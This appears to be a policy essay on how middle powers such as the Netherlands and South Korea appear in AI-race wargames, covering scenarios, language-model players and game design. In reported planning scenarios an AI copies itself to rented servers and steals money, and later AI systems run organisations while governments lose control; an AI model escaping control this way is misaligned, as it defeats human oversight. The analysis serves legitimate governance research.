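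A small addition to the moratorium model shows how outsiders could influence whether rivals pause. Suppose a coalition penalizes any state that races while its rival pauses, with a penalty equal to a tenth of the value of a safe win. In the first row of the table, the threshold for pausing alongside a rival then falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. If the penalty were a fifth of the value of a safe win, pausing would be the better choice even for a state that considered losing control no worse than losing the race. But if winning means permanent dominance of the world, middle powers may be unable to impose a penalty that large.

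Middle powers could also try to change the other numbers. If Davidson's second stage succeeded, and the winner's AI could not attack other countries, *W* would be smaller for the losing great power too. Middle powers might raise *C* by persuading leaders that the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues offer some evidence of this, though they don't treat it as a middle-power strategy. They cite Britain's 2023 summit, its safety institute and a South Korean research centre to show that governments increasingly worry about losing control. These examples show that officials are concerned, but not how an American president would weigh a catastrophe against victory over China.

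### Five futures for Europe

A middle power's room to act also depends on how fast AI advances and how many organisations control it. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five scenarios that differ in these two respects, each with two endings. The last column below is a judgement based on those scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of AI and who leads | What happens to Europe | Room for middle powers |
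|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Slow; many developers and open models | One country's leading company almost catches up | Wide |
| Big AI | Steady; three American companies hold about 85 percent of the market | Its AI stays 12 to 18 months behind despite large new computing centres | Narrow |
| Diplomacy | Fast; a few companies, under growing state control after an accident | It funds safety research and helps write the rules | Wide on safety, narrow on military AI |
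| Arms Race | Fast; secret American and Chinese state projects | The United States coerces it, but it may later become an inspector | Narrow until the great powers reach a stalemate |
| Take-off | Fastest; one American and one Chinese company automate their research | It adopts open Chinese models and moves closer to Beijing | Some at first, then hardly any |

Slow progress helps Europe much less if a few foreign companies control the technology. In one ending of Big AI, the European Union tries to strengthen its data protection rules, and the American companies threaten to reduce their services or leave. European businesses depend on those services so heavily that the Union weakens the rules after months of negotiation. Davidson's advice to adopt American AI as widely as possible could lead to this outcome. His remedy would be for Europe to use its physical industry and chip supplies as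 leverage, which the Europeans in this story never do.

Arms Race shows that middle powers can gain influence even when AI advances quickly. At first, the United States blocks European equipment sales to China without warning, and the European Union backs down from a public dispute after a threat to withdraw American AI products. Later, China offers a pause on military AI. Britain and India try to arrange talks, but the United States refuses because nobody can verify the deal. One ending is war. In the other, a nuclear standoff leads to a truce, and the EU and several neutral countries station auditors at data centres and chip factories. The EU then argues that it cannot inspect advanced AI without having some of its own, and the great powers reluctantly agree.

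That ending supports Tran's view that great powers may need trusted outsiders to verify their promises. But the outsiders gain this role only after a crisis that could have killed millions, and only because the great powers are deadlocked. The story also assumes that both great powers would let European auditors in, and any plan that relies on middle powers to verify a treaty rests on a similar assumption.

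In Diplomacy, an AI system copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating. Britain hosts a new global institute, and the European Commission gives 35 percent of the capacity of its largest computing centres to safety research. The United States and China later agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models. In the better ending, they partly relax this ban after safety researchers make progress, and a licensing treaty follows. In the worse ending, the ban, which was meant to make AI safer, stays in force and leaves foreign safety institutes less able to help because they have only older models to study.

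Europe keeps a little influence for much of Take-off because it is a large market for open models. The leading Chinese company consults European policymakers before a major release. By 2030, however, AI systems are running entire organisations, and the people nominally in charge mostly approve what the systems recommend. The US and Chinese governments have also lost much of their control by then.

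These are stories meant to help policymakers plan, and some of their dates have already passed. Big AI has Europe's gigafactories opening in early 2026, but the Commission did not open its tender until that July. AI progress did not stall in 2026, so a plateau would have to start later and from a much higher level.

The scenarios also share some ideas with the other exercises. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* lists Kokotajlo, Davidson, Cass-Beggs and da Mota among the people who gave advice, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse the result. Juijn also helped write *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*. When these works agree that Europe will struggle to catch up, the agreement partly reflects discussions among their authors.

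## Language models as players and adjudicators

An AI language model could cheaply play a role that games with human players leave unfilled, and it might propose moves that the author of a written model would miss. Contrary Sim already uses one as its game master, but fully automated open-ended games are still unusual. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues surveyed 100 works on AI in wargames for *Shall We Play a Game?* and found few attempts to automate games in which both players and adjudicator can improvise.

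### How Snow Globe works

Snow Globe is an open-source program from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe how it runs a round:

1. The program sends each player agent the history of the game so far, a written persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?"
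2. Each agent answers in free text without seeing what the others plan.
3. A "control" agent, the adjudicator, turns all the plans into a story of what happens over the next month or year. The instruction "Include unexpected consequences" makes it add events that no player intended, such as riots.
4. The story joins the history, and the next round begins.

A designer can give a player an incomplete history. This would suit a government like Australia's, which did not learn of the Medicare breach for months. People can take over any seat, including the adjudicator's. Team agents collect an answer from each member, and a designated leader combines them. Teams can contain other teams, so a designer could model the European Union as a team of 27 cabinets. But the leader writes the final answer, so no member has a veto.

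Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas matter by running a dispute between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three pairings of dove and hawk personas. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but 14 is clearly higher. However, the doves were instructed to avoid war "at all costs", so the test shows that a model follows explicit orders about war, which is easier than portraying a particular country.

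The adjudicator sometimes repeats itself or invents plans that the players never made. A South Korean agent might refuse an American offer and then read in the next update that it had accepted. Hogan and Brennen still consider invention essential, because an adjudicator has to make up outcomes when no rule applies.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of Snow Globe that the CIA and In-Q-Tel ran with six human players in April 2025. The players worked on a crisis among countries with fictional names, helped by AI assistants that ran on GPT-4o. They could choose from six personas, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician. Three-quarters of the survey's respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.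 The trial did not measure whether the suggestions were any good.

These assistants advised human players rather than replacing them, which may be the easier way to improve how a middle power is played. A player who knows Dutch politics but not export law could ask for help with the law. The choice of model matters, though. In earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. If a Dutch agent proposed talks every round, a designer would need to check whether this came from the briefing or the model.

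### An AI Russia against NATO officers

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game at George Mason University's National Security Institute in which people played the smaller states and an AI played their adversary. The game took place in November 2025 with 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries, including Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and the United States. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard.

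Each turn, the countries submitted their own priorities and then had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, but any country could still act alone. This gives a middle power more freedom than Contrary Sim's merged coalition does.

ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. Its prompt listed weighted national priorities and the influence of Russian institutions, giving Putin's regime the most weight. An escalation penalty averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model had to use all this to produce one national decision, which could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked the decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

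When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The allies then split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. The Ottawa workshop had no opposing players, and an opponent that provokes such disagreement would have been useful there.

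The attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged the AI's behaviour. They found it coherent over several turns, and its deniable pressure short of open war seemed recognisably Russian. But it was too rational. The AI never made a nuclear threat or contacted another leader directly, and its ministries worked together without delays or corruption. Wolfe puts this down partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to the tendency of language models to produce reasonable, consensus-like answers.

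The weights were also meant to respond to events. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, but this hardly changed what the AI did. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose gradual pressure scores 6.5 overall and a sudden strike 4.9, and the defence ministry rates them 6 and 9. Adding 0.1 to the ministry's weight raises the totals to 7.1 and 5.8, so gradual pressure still wins. Wolfe suggests much larger shifts after events such as a public humiliation.

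The AI also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a maritime convention that does not allow one, an error the Latvian attaché noticed. In a game where an AI plays the Netherlands and nobody present is Dutch, an invented clause of Dutch export law could easily go unnoticed.

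The reviewers were judging plausibility without a human-run Russia to compare. Their criticisms of specific moves are therefore more useful than their overall verdict.

### Simulated players and real ones

The best-known direct comparison of human and model players is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 107 national security experts play advisers to the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then simulated teams of players in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 only eight.

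The simulated discussions were much less convincing. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Snow Globe's personas probably had more effect because they stated each leader's goals. If so, a designer should give a South Korean agent not only a national biography but also specific objectives, such as keeping Samsung's factories in China supplied. The agent's behaviour will depend heavily on how well the designer understands the South Korean government's aims.

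Newer models do not clearly match people better than older ones. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with groups of American graduate students in four simulations. Every actor made one economic, one security and one political choice per round, from menus of three to six options. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, with Gemini and Claude the closest, and 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second. Choosing at random from such menus would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time.

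The second-round result is partly an effect of the method. The students discussed the outcome of the first round before choosing again, whereas the prompt told the models to write both rounds in a single answer. The models therefore made their second choices without information about the first-round outcome. That answer also covered every country, so no agent had private information or had to predict what the others would do.

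Solopova and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as cooperative and cautious. The most common category, "strategic stability and de-escalation", accounted for about a third of the main justifications. But that category also includes deterrence and the balance of power, so a model could threaten an opponent and still count as seeking stability. Every model's actions became more severe in the second round.

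Recent models were not at all cautious in Payne's (2026) *AI Arms and Influence*, which set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 nuclear crises between two fictional superpowers. None ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. Deadlines also changed their performance. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit.

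Payne's game has only two states, but its players' refusal to give way would be a serious flaw in a middle-power player. Small states often have to back down, and an agent playing South Korea should at least consider it if the United States threatens to withdraw the waivers that Korean chip factories depend on.

### Middle powers with their own agents

Several simulations include language-model agents that play middle powers, but no proper comparison of their behaviour with that of great-power agents appears to have been published. It is therefore unknown whether an agent playing Japan acts like Japan, like a smaller United States, or like a textbook mediator.

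Solopova and colleagues were nearly able to answer this. Ten of the 16 seats in their three international simulations belonged to governments other than the United States, China and Russia. These governments included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The published results do not report each country separately, although the underlying choices would presumably allow it.

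*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) gives smaller states the widest range of actions. In its game about American pressure to acquire Greenland, AI agents play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, Canada, Russia and NATO. All six choose from the same eight actions, which include making an offer, applying economic pressure, threatening to leave an alliance and conceding. They choose simultaneously in each of five rounds and can react to earlier moves. Greenland, with about 56,000 people, can choose a military build-up just as the United States can, but having the same options does not make the players equally strong.

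In the English-language games, players cooperated 87 percent of the time under the basic prompt. The share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent when the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility, but was 10.9 percent when the prompt stressed international law and self-determination. A designer could therefore make the same players look aggressive or peaceful by rewriting the prompt. These percentages combine all six roles. Adl and Williams say that models playing Denmark gave heavy weight to international norms, which is the nearest thing to evidence of a distinct middle-power style, but their main tables do not show Denmark's results separately.

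A mock program that stood in for the real models apparently produced 1,160 of the 3,615 game files, and another 270 are of uncertain origin. These two groups include about 15 percent of the English games, and Adl and Williams could not confirm that any of the Danish or Chinese games were real. This undermines one of their most striking results, that the United States sometimes won concessions peacefully, usually by negotiating with Denmark and ignoring Greenland. Of the 58 games that ended this way, 49 were in Danish or Chinese.

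A country's name alone can change what a model recommends, and not always towards diplomacy. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tests the advice models give in foreign-policy crises. In its published example, the two models were more likely to recommend escalation to France and Britain than to the other countries shown. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports that models often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than the United States and Britain. The models were older and answered separate questions, and France and Britain are nuclear powers with long records of military intervention. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that models turn every middle power into a mediator.

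Simulations about AI itself offer even less. ETHGlobal's *DeAI simulation*, from a programming event, has separate agents for the United States, China, the European Union and a rogue AI called Aurora-9. Aurora-9 belongs to a small laboratory in Dubai, but the Emirati government has no agent, and no results are available. In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play the company that made them, and a jury of models updates the world. No middle power is represented. One reader of the project's post asked whether there was any evidence that the agents behaved reasonably, and the same question applies to all these projects.

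### What model-only games are evidence of

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Panda and Reddie argue that it is a category error to treat games between models as wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure. It shows how and why people with particular careers, loyalties and fears reach a decision, which they can explain in the debrief, whereas when models play, the results show how the models behave. They suspect that models escalate readily because published writing on strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat.

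They would rather use AI to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, help adjudicators and analyse transcripts. This could still help middle powers. In Intelligence Rising, for example, an AI assistant could draft the Dutch and Korean responses for the facilitator, although those countries would remain non-player states.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, accept that model-only games reveal much more about models than about how people would fight a war. They argue that models are still worth studying because governments will increasingly take advice from them. Models are also easier to control than people. A researcher can change one sentence in a briefing and play hundreds of games in hours, whereas the same games with human players would take months.

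In a small test by League and Dawson, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, even after one received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in allowing free-form moves. They propose varying the goals and the type of move separately, which they think would take a few hundred runs of one model.

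More runs will not correct a model's bias. League and Dawson compare the bias to a butcher's thumb on a scale, where weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. If a simulated South Korea accepts an American offer in half of its games, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 runs and about three with 1,000. But if the real government would accept only a fifth of such offers, both estimates are 30 points too high, and the smaller margin makes the second look more reliable than it is.

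Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A simulated Netherlands might likewise keep hosting summits because so much writing describes middle powers as conveners, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The category error therefore matters most when an analyst wants to predict what a government will do, and much less when the analyst is looking for new options. If one run in 200 produces a Korean counter-offer that none of the participants had considered, an official from Seoul can judge whether it would work, regardless of where it came from.

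## Designing a full action space for a middle power

An unexpected counter-offer from South Korea is useful only if the game's rules allow it and give the United States a reason to care about it. Few existing exercises do both. The third column of the table below covers what a middle power in particular can attempt.

| Exercise | How middle powers appear | What they can attempt | Resources | Time covered | Who decides results | Published evidence |
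|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Facilitator speaks for them | Nothing of their own | Four scores and AI talent | 8 to 12 years | Facilitator and dice | Facilitators' memories of 43 games |
| The Endgame | Absent since the EU team went | Nothing | None | Three rounds | Game master | One participant's account |
| Contrary Sim | One merged coalition | One to three free, secret actions a round | None to spend; four private scores | Two years | Language model | Rules and role sheets |
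| REAIM war game | Organisers play Sago | Nothing of its own | Funds, units, AI capabilities | Three turns of 6 to 12 months, with jumps between | Argument, then a die | Rules |
| AI Futures Project exercise | Europe sometimes has a player | Free actions, if played | Mainly compute | Months | Facilitator, sometimes dice | Players' accounts of a few sessions |
| Day After AGI | Background to an American committee | Nothing | None | Two turns of one crisis | Nobody; the script is fixed | Reports on each scenario |
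| European FlowGPT exercise | Officials play their own cabinet | Any domestic or diplomatic measure | None to spend | Two turns of one crisis | Nobody; the script is fixed | Combined findings from three sessions |
| Ottawa workshop | Officials and experts advise Canada | Proposals | None | Five versions of 2030 | Nobody | Summary of each group's views |
| NATO Arctic game | Each ally has a player | Joint response, or action alone | Stated national priorities | One crisis | AI Russia, checked by a gamemaster | Reviews of one game |

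No exercise in the table combines a dedicated player for a middle power, a resource that the great powers need, and enough time for withholding that resource to harm them. The Arctic game nearly meets the first condition, but Wolfe designed it to test whether an AI could play Russia credibly, so the freedom it gave Norway was incidental. Intelligence Rising and Day After AGI have been run the most times, but neither regularly includes a middle-power player.

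### Free or menu actions

Matlin and colleagues point out that a designer decides separately how much freedom to give the players and how much to give the adjudicator. Players can make open-ended moves even if the adjudicator must follow fixed rules. In the board game Twilight Imperium, players bargain in ordinary language but record each deal in goods and promissory notes that anyone can check. A Dutch player could likewise offer Washington any bargain, and the organiser would record it as a specific term such as "no machines to China until month 18".

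Most players enjoy free moves more than menus, but free moves take longer to write and much longer to judge. A menu, however, can determine the result. In Lux Capital's *Experimental Automata*, a game about AI summits, each of the 20 summits has the status quo as its middle option, and most debates end with players choosing it.

A briefing can narrow the moves players consider even when the rules allow anything. In Contrary Sim, Contrary Research's *EU & Global Coalition* role sheet lists five assets: the EU AI Act, a reputation for setting standards, possible partners such as Japan and South Korea, Britain's testing institute, and a market of 450 million consumers. It omits the lithography machines. The sheet for the American team, Contrary Research's *United States Government*, includes control of chip exports. A coalition player who knows the chip industry could still write "stop servicing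 the machines", but most people will work from the sheet. Allowing free moves and adding a short, accurate list of what the country controls would take the designer an afternoon and hardly slow the game.

### Priced or unpriced moves

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, written by a playtester of The Endgame, describes how hard it was to tell what the game master would allow, such as whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert as one action and still do something else. Phoenix kept the rules light so that people could learn them fast, which helps in a short session.

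Prices prevent many of these arguments and give a small state something to sell. They also give teams reasons to talk. In the REAIM game described by de Nooijer and Stolk, four of the weaker teams cannot do research, so they have to get AI capabilities from a team that can. The drawbacks are that someone has to keep the accounts every turn and that each price is the designer's guess.

The game should charge a player for an embargo mainly while it is in force. A government spends almost nothing to refuse an export licence, but it loses sales and goodwill every month the refusal lasts. If the designer charges a large fee at the start and nothing afterwards, the player has no reason to lift the embargo.

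### Equal or unequal numbers of actions

Every group in *agi development role playing game* gets one private action and up to two public ones per round, whoever it represents. Equal numbers are easy to explain and keep everybody busy. They exaggerate what a small foreign ministry can do at once, although a designer can correct for this by making its actions less effective. The REAIM game instead gave Korbash three times as many orders as the cartel. That is probably closer to real capacity, but the cartel's players spend a lot of time watching.

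Each extra action requires another ruling from the facilitator. Intelligence Rising has four teams with two policy actions each, so the facilitator makes eight rulings a turn. If the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined with two actions each, there would be 14. At two minutes each, the rulings would take 28 minutes of a half-hour turn.

Giving each middle power one planned action and one reaction would take less time to adjudicate. The reaction would let a player answer an offer or threat as soon as it arrives. It seldom needs a ruling, because the player decides whether to accept or refuse, so the adjudicator would make about 11 rulings in about 22 minutes. That is still too long for a half-hour turn, so the organisers would have to lengthen the turn or use a second adjudicator.

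### Own or shared goals

oiip argues that the United States and China are in an AI race that the first to finish wins, but that other states are not, because they can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. If that is right, a Dutch team should be able to succeed by keeping its access to AI and control of its own export policy, whoever wins the race.

Separate goals are more realistic and give weak teams a reason to keep playing. Each team then needs its own briefing and scoring, and the simplest option is not to rank the teams.

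Drawing on their experience of designing an exercise for EU diplomats, Parkes and McQuay (2021) argue in *The Use of Games in Strategic Foresight* that players who share a goal take more risks and admit weaknesses that their institutions prefer to ignore. Adversarial play, they argue, can reinforce people's existing ideas about how an opponent behaves. This is a good reason to give ministers in one cabinet a shared goal. It is less persuasive for a team of several governments, where the temptation to defect is part of what the game should explore. Giving a few players a global goal while everyone else pursues national ones does not help much either. Lux Capital tried this and found that those players rarely influenced policy unless their aims matched other countries' financial interests.

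### Domestic vetoes

The facilitator of Intelligence Rising can make an American team roll again to get past Congress. In Contrary Sim, the coalition's role sheet says that unanimity among 27 member states is fragile and that Europe takes months to act, but the rules let the coalition act as fast as any other player.

A game can represent a veto with a die roll or a player. If a Dutch export halt needs three approvals, each 80 percent likely, it would go ahead about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Rolling for the approvals takes a minute, but nobody learns anything from it. Arguing with a second Dutch player who represents parliament might take ten minutes, and the other teams would have to sit through it, but it could easily be the most interesting conversation in the room.

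Domestic vetoes can strengthen a state as well as weaken it. A minister may get a better offer from Washington by truthfully saying that parliament will reject a worse one. Giving vetoes to one government but not to its rivals harms realism most, since the rivals then look decisive only because the designer left out their vetoes.

### Secret moves

Secrecy would let the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agree on a common position before the United States could make a separate offer to any of them. Players also enjoy acting in secret. But some of a middle power's best moves work only in public. A threat can deter only those who have heard it, and a halt in ASML's shipments could not stay secret because customers would notice the first missed delivery.

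The adjudicator has to read secret notes, resolve them privately and remember who knows what, while the other teams wait. The REAIM designers avoided some of this work by writing each unit's AI capabilities on its underside. A middle power could use a sealed card in the same way. Before the talks, the Dutch player writes down the offer that would be enough to end an embargo. The player turns the card over only when somebody meets that offer, so the adjudicator has nothing to do until then.

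### Length of turn

The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a version of the AI Futures Project exercise in which each half-hour turn covers one to three months. Three years would take at least 12 turns, or six hours. The same period takes about 45 minutes in Intelligence Rising, where each turn covers two years.

Long turns save time but lose the order of events, because the adjudicator may resolve an embargo, the retaliation and the settlement in a single ruling. Short turns preserve the order, but the session usually ends before the embargo causes a shortage. Nine-month turns are a reasonable compromise, since four of them cover three years of game time in two hours of play. A designer could also copy the REAIM game and jump ahead between turns, as long as the adjudicator keeps a list of pending effects. Players may feel cheated by a jump if they would have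 acted during it.

### An export halt in numbers

Suppose a state halts exports of chip-making machines to a rival whose computing power would otherwise double every year, and the halt cuts that growth to 1.3 times a year. After *t* years the rival has (1.3/2)^*t* = 0.65^*t* of the compute it would have had, which is 28 percent less after nine months and 73 percent less after three years. The rival's compute still grows, but after three years it reaches 2.2 times its starting level instead of eight times.

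Each month of the halt delays the rival by about 0.62 months (1 − log₂ 1.3). A nine-month halt delays it by between five and six months, and a three-year halt by about 22 months.

These figures overstate the exporter's leverage, because factories keep the machines they already have and the rival looks for substitutes and can retaliate. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Rival's compute after nine months | After three years |
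|---|---|---|
| None | 28% less | 73% less |
| Machines already delivered keep growth at 2 times for the first year | No difference | 58% less |
| Substitutes raise growth from 1.3 to 1.6 times in the third year | No difference | 48% less |
| Retaliation makes the exporter resume sales after six months | No difference | 19% less |

In the last row, six months of missing deliveries reduce the rival's growth for six months, starting a year later. Retaliation matters more than substitution here because it takes effect immediately. If the rival cuts off AI models and cloud services on the first day, and this and the lost machine sales together cost the exporter €1 billion a month, the exporter will have lost €6 billion when it gives in after six months. The rival's chip supply will not yet have fallen. If four partners shared the cost equally with the exporter, each of the five would lose €200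 million a month and might hold out much longer.

Under free adjudication, a facilitator decides the result of an action after considering stockpiles, allies and tempers. Nine months into an embargo, one facilitator might rule that nothing has changed and another that the rival has lost a quarter of its compute, and both could justify their rulings from what happened in the game. A ruling takes a couple of minutes and can account for clever details, such as an offer to keep servicing old machines. The method becomes harder to apply in the third year, when the facilitator has to remember an embargo that everyone else has stopped discussing.

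A game with power scores models the move less well. Under the dice rule assumed earlier for Intelligence Rising, an exporter with two points succeeds at an easy action 56 percent of the time. The halt therefore fails 44 percent of the time, even though a government can stop the export by refusing a licence. Two countries with two points each also have the same odds, even if one has a monopoly on the machines and the other has none. And if a success takes one unit off the rival's research, a three-year embargo does no more damage than a nine-month one.

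A dedicated chokepoint rule would work from a card prepared before the game:

1. The exporting player announces the halt, which takes effect without a roll.
2. The organiser marks the turn in which the rival's existing machines stop being enough.
3. From that turn, the rival's compute grows 1.3 times a year instead of 2.
4. The rival can pay for substitutes, which raise its growth after a stated delay.
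5. The rival can retaliate with anything on its own card, and both sides pay every turn until someone backs down.

Each ruling then takes seconds, and players can spend their time deciding whether to hold out. The designer must prepare a separate card in advance for memory, chemicals and every other input. Real governments would not know the timetable so exactly, so players should see only a range, with the true figure in a sealed envelope. A more serious difficulty is that whoever writes 1.3 on the card has largely decided how much the exporter matters.

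### The circularity problem

Suppose a designer believes that middle powers have no influence over AI and therefore gives them no levers. They will have no influence in the game, but this is no evidence for the designer's belief, because it would have happened even if the belief were false. The same problem arises if another designer believes the opposite and writes a card on which an export halt stops the rival's growth entirely. The Netherlands then forces a treaty, and would have done so whatever the real effect of withholding lithography machines.

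Lux Capital reports that most of the policies in its summit game help countries already at the frontier, which makes it hard for a country like India to catch up. Catching up may well be hard in the real world too, but in the game the difficulty results from the policies the designers wrote.

A wider action space does not remove the circularity, because somebody still decides what the actions achieve. One way to reduce it is to take the numbers on the card from evidence outside the game, such as how quickly Korean firms replaced Japanese chemicals or how China's chip output changed after the country lost access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. Few such cases exist, and none involves an embargo against the United States.

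Designers can also run the game with several values and look for a threshold. If American players change course when the halt cuts growth to 1.3 times but ignore it at 1.6, the result depends on the growth figure, and engineers can argue about which figure is realistic.

The other way is to pay most attention to results that go against the design. If players never use a powerful option, the designer's decision to give it to them cannot explain that. For the same reason, the coup attempt in The Endgame is more informative than a cyberattack by China's players would have been. The card also does not determine whether Japan joins an embargo, whether Washington responds with threats or money, or how many months a Dutch minister can tolerate the losses. Games are a sensible way to study those choices.

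### The case for leaving middle powers out

A designer might reply that a game should reflect real power, even if that bores some players. The United States and China dominate AI computing power, and theoretical work on the race often begins with those two alone, as *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does. Giving a country its own team suggests that it is important, and students who watch a Dutch team bargain with an American one for four hours may leave thinking that the two countries are peers. Players also want something to do, so a volunteer will make a move every turn even when the government they represent would really wait and see.

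*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports Leicht's argument that middle powers' domestic regulation was always a marginal way to restrain frontier development and is now counterproductive. In Leicht's view, the urge for sovereignty leaves these states on a "permanent periphery". If Leicht is right, players would learn the wrong lesson from a game that rewards Europe for passing laws.

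Much of this is right. In a two-hour exercise about what an American committee would do about a rogue AI, a facilitator with a good chokepoint card will work better than a Dutch player with little to do. Leicht's criticism is a reason to weaken the regulatory lever in a game about who builds superintelligence. It matters less in a game about how companies use their models, because *Mapping* defines AI middle powers partly by their influence over how developers deploy models and what those developers must demonstrate. It doesn't apply to lithography machines, or to whether great powers would want the outside verifiers that Tran describes.

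Realism is a reason to give middle powers the right weight, not to leave them out. A realistic Dutch role has poor odds at nearly everything but a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. When the United States wanted to keep those machines out of China, it had to persuade the Dutch government. A game without a Dutch government skips that step, which is also unrealistic and favours stronger powers.

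### Limits of the evidence

Even a well-designed game provides little evidence if it runs only a few times. League and Dawson found that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had not run enough control games or properly measured statistical significance. If a European player would change the outcome in half of all possible sessions, a designer who runs three sessions still has a one in eight chance of seeing Europe change nothing, and might then reasonably cut the role.

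The players are seldom a fair sample either. In Adler's session, the organisers had chosen each participant for a particular role. People who volunteer for a game about an AI race probably believe that one is under way. A Korean trade official who thinks the subject is overblown won't attend, so the game loses the most useful information about how Seoul would behave.

Playing a role changes what people believe. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people with the same data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role. Someone who has played the Dutch prime minister for four hours will tend to leave convinced that the Netherlands matters. The debrief is therefore poor evidence of whether it does, though it is still good evidence of the player's reasons.

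Sponsors also have preferences, and a foreign ministry that pays for a game about middle powers would probably like to hear that they are influential. Parkes and McQuay recall that Japanese officers in the Second World War refloated their sunken battleships whenever a wargame went badly, and played again until they won. The two designers had a milder version of this problem in 2020, when they built an exercise to help EU diplomats confront the taboo of working with governments that have criminal ties. They discovered that the diplomats already wanted an excuse to work with them.

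Finally, League and Dawson note that games push players to act more than real life does. This badly distorts how a small state is portrayed, because waiting is often its best policy. A Dutch team that passes in half its turns, for example, might be portraying its government well. The rules should let players pass without embarrassment, and the organisers should count how often they do.

### A test that changes one thing

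A proper test would change only the middle power's action space. In both versions, a player represents the Netherlands with the same goals, speaking time and list of what the country controls. The scenario, the chokepoint card and the adjudicator's instructions also stay the same. In the narrow version, the player can make speeches, host talks, and join or decline agreements. In the full version, the player can also halt exports, demand payment, form secret coalitions and break promises. The organisers assign players and versions at random.

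The measure of influence should depend as little as possible on the card. Before each negotiation, the American and Chinese teams would write down the move they would make if there were no talks, and afterwards they would submit their real move. Someone who does not know which version they were playing would compare the two moves and record whether the plan changed. Plans will often change for reasons unrelated to the Netherlands, so the organisers should compare how often they change in each version. They should also record final compute, any treaty and the number of passes, and publish this list of measures before the first session.

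The number of games needed depends on how much the full action space changes the great-power teams' behaviour. If these teams substantially change their plans in 30 percent of narrow games and 50 percent of full ones, the organisers need more than 90 games of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the figures are 20 and 80 percent, they need about ten of each. RAND ran 52 shorter sessions in about a year, so 20 four-hour games with human players are feasible, but nearly 200 are not.

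Language models could play the larger number of games. League and Dawson suggest keeping a local copy of the model for their own proposed experiment on escalation, so that a supplier's update does not change the players halfway through. Three hundred runs would allow about 100 for each of the two versions and another 100 with no Dutch player. In this third group, the adjudicator would hold the Dutch card and could use everything on it. Comparing the third group with the full version would separate the value of the levers from the value of having a player whose job is to use them.

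The model runs would need to be checked against games with human players, because a model that always or never backs down could hide the effect of a threat in every run. Officials from the relevant ministries could play the 20 human games, with someone who knows Dutch export policy in the Dutch role. If the full action space leads the models to change their plans more often but has no such effect on the officials, the officials' result should count for more, even with a much larger margin of error.

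The organisers would then repeat the model runs with weaker cards, where an export halt cuts growth only to 1.6 or 1.8 times, to find the point at which Washington stops responding to the threat of a halt. If the full action space made no difference even at 1.3 times, designers of four-team games would have a much better reason to leave out the Netherlands than their memory of a few trial sessions.
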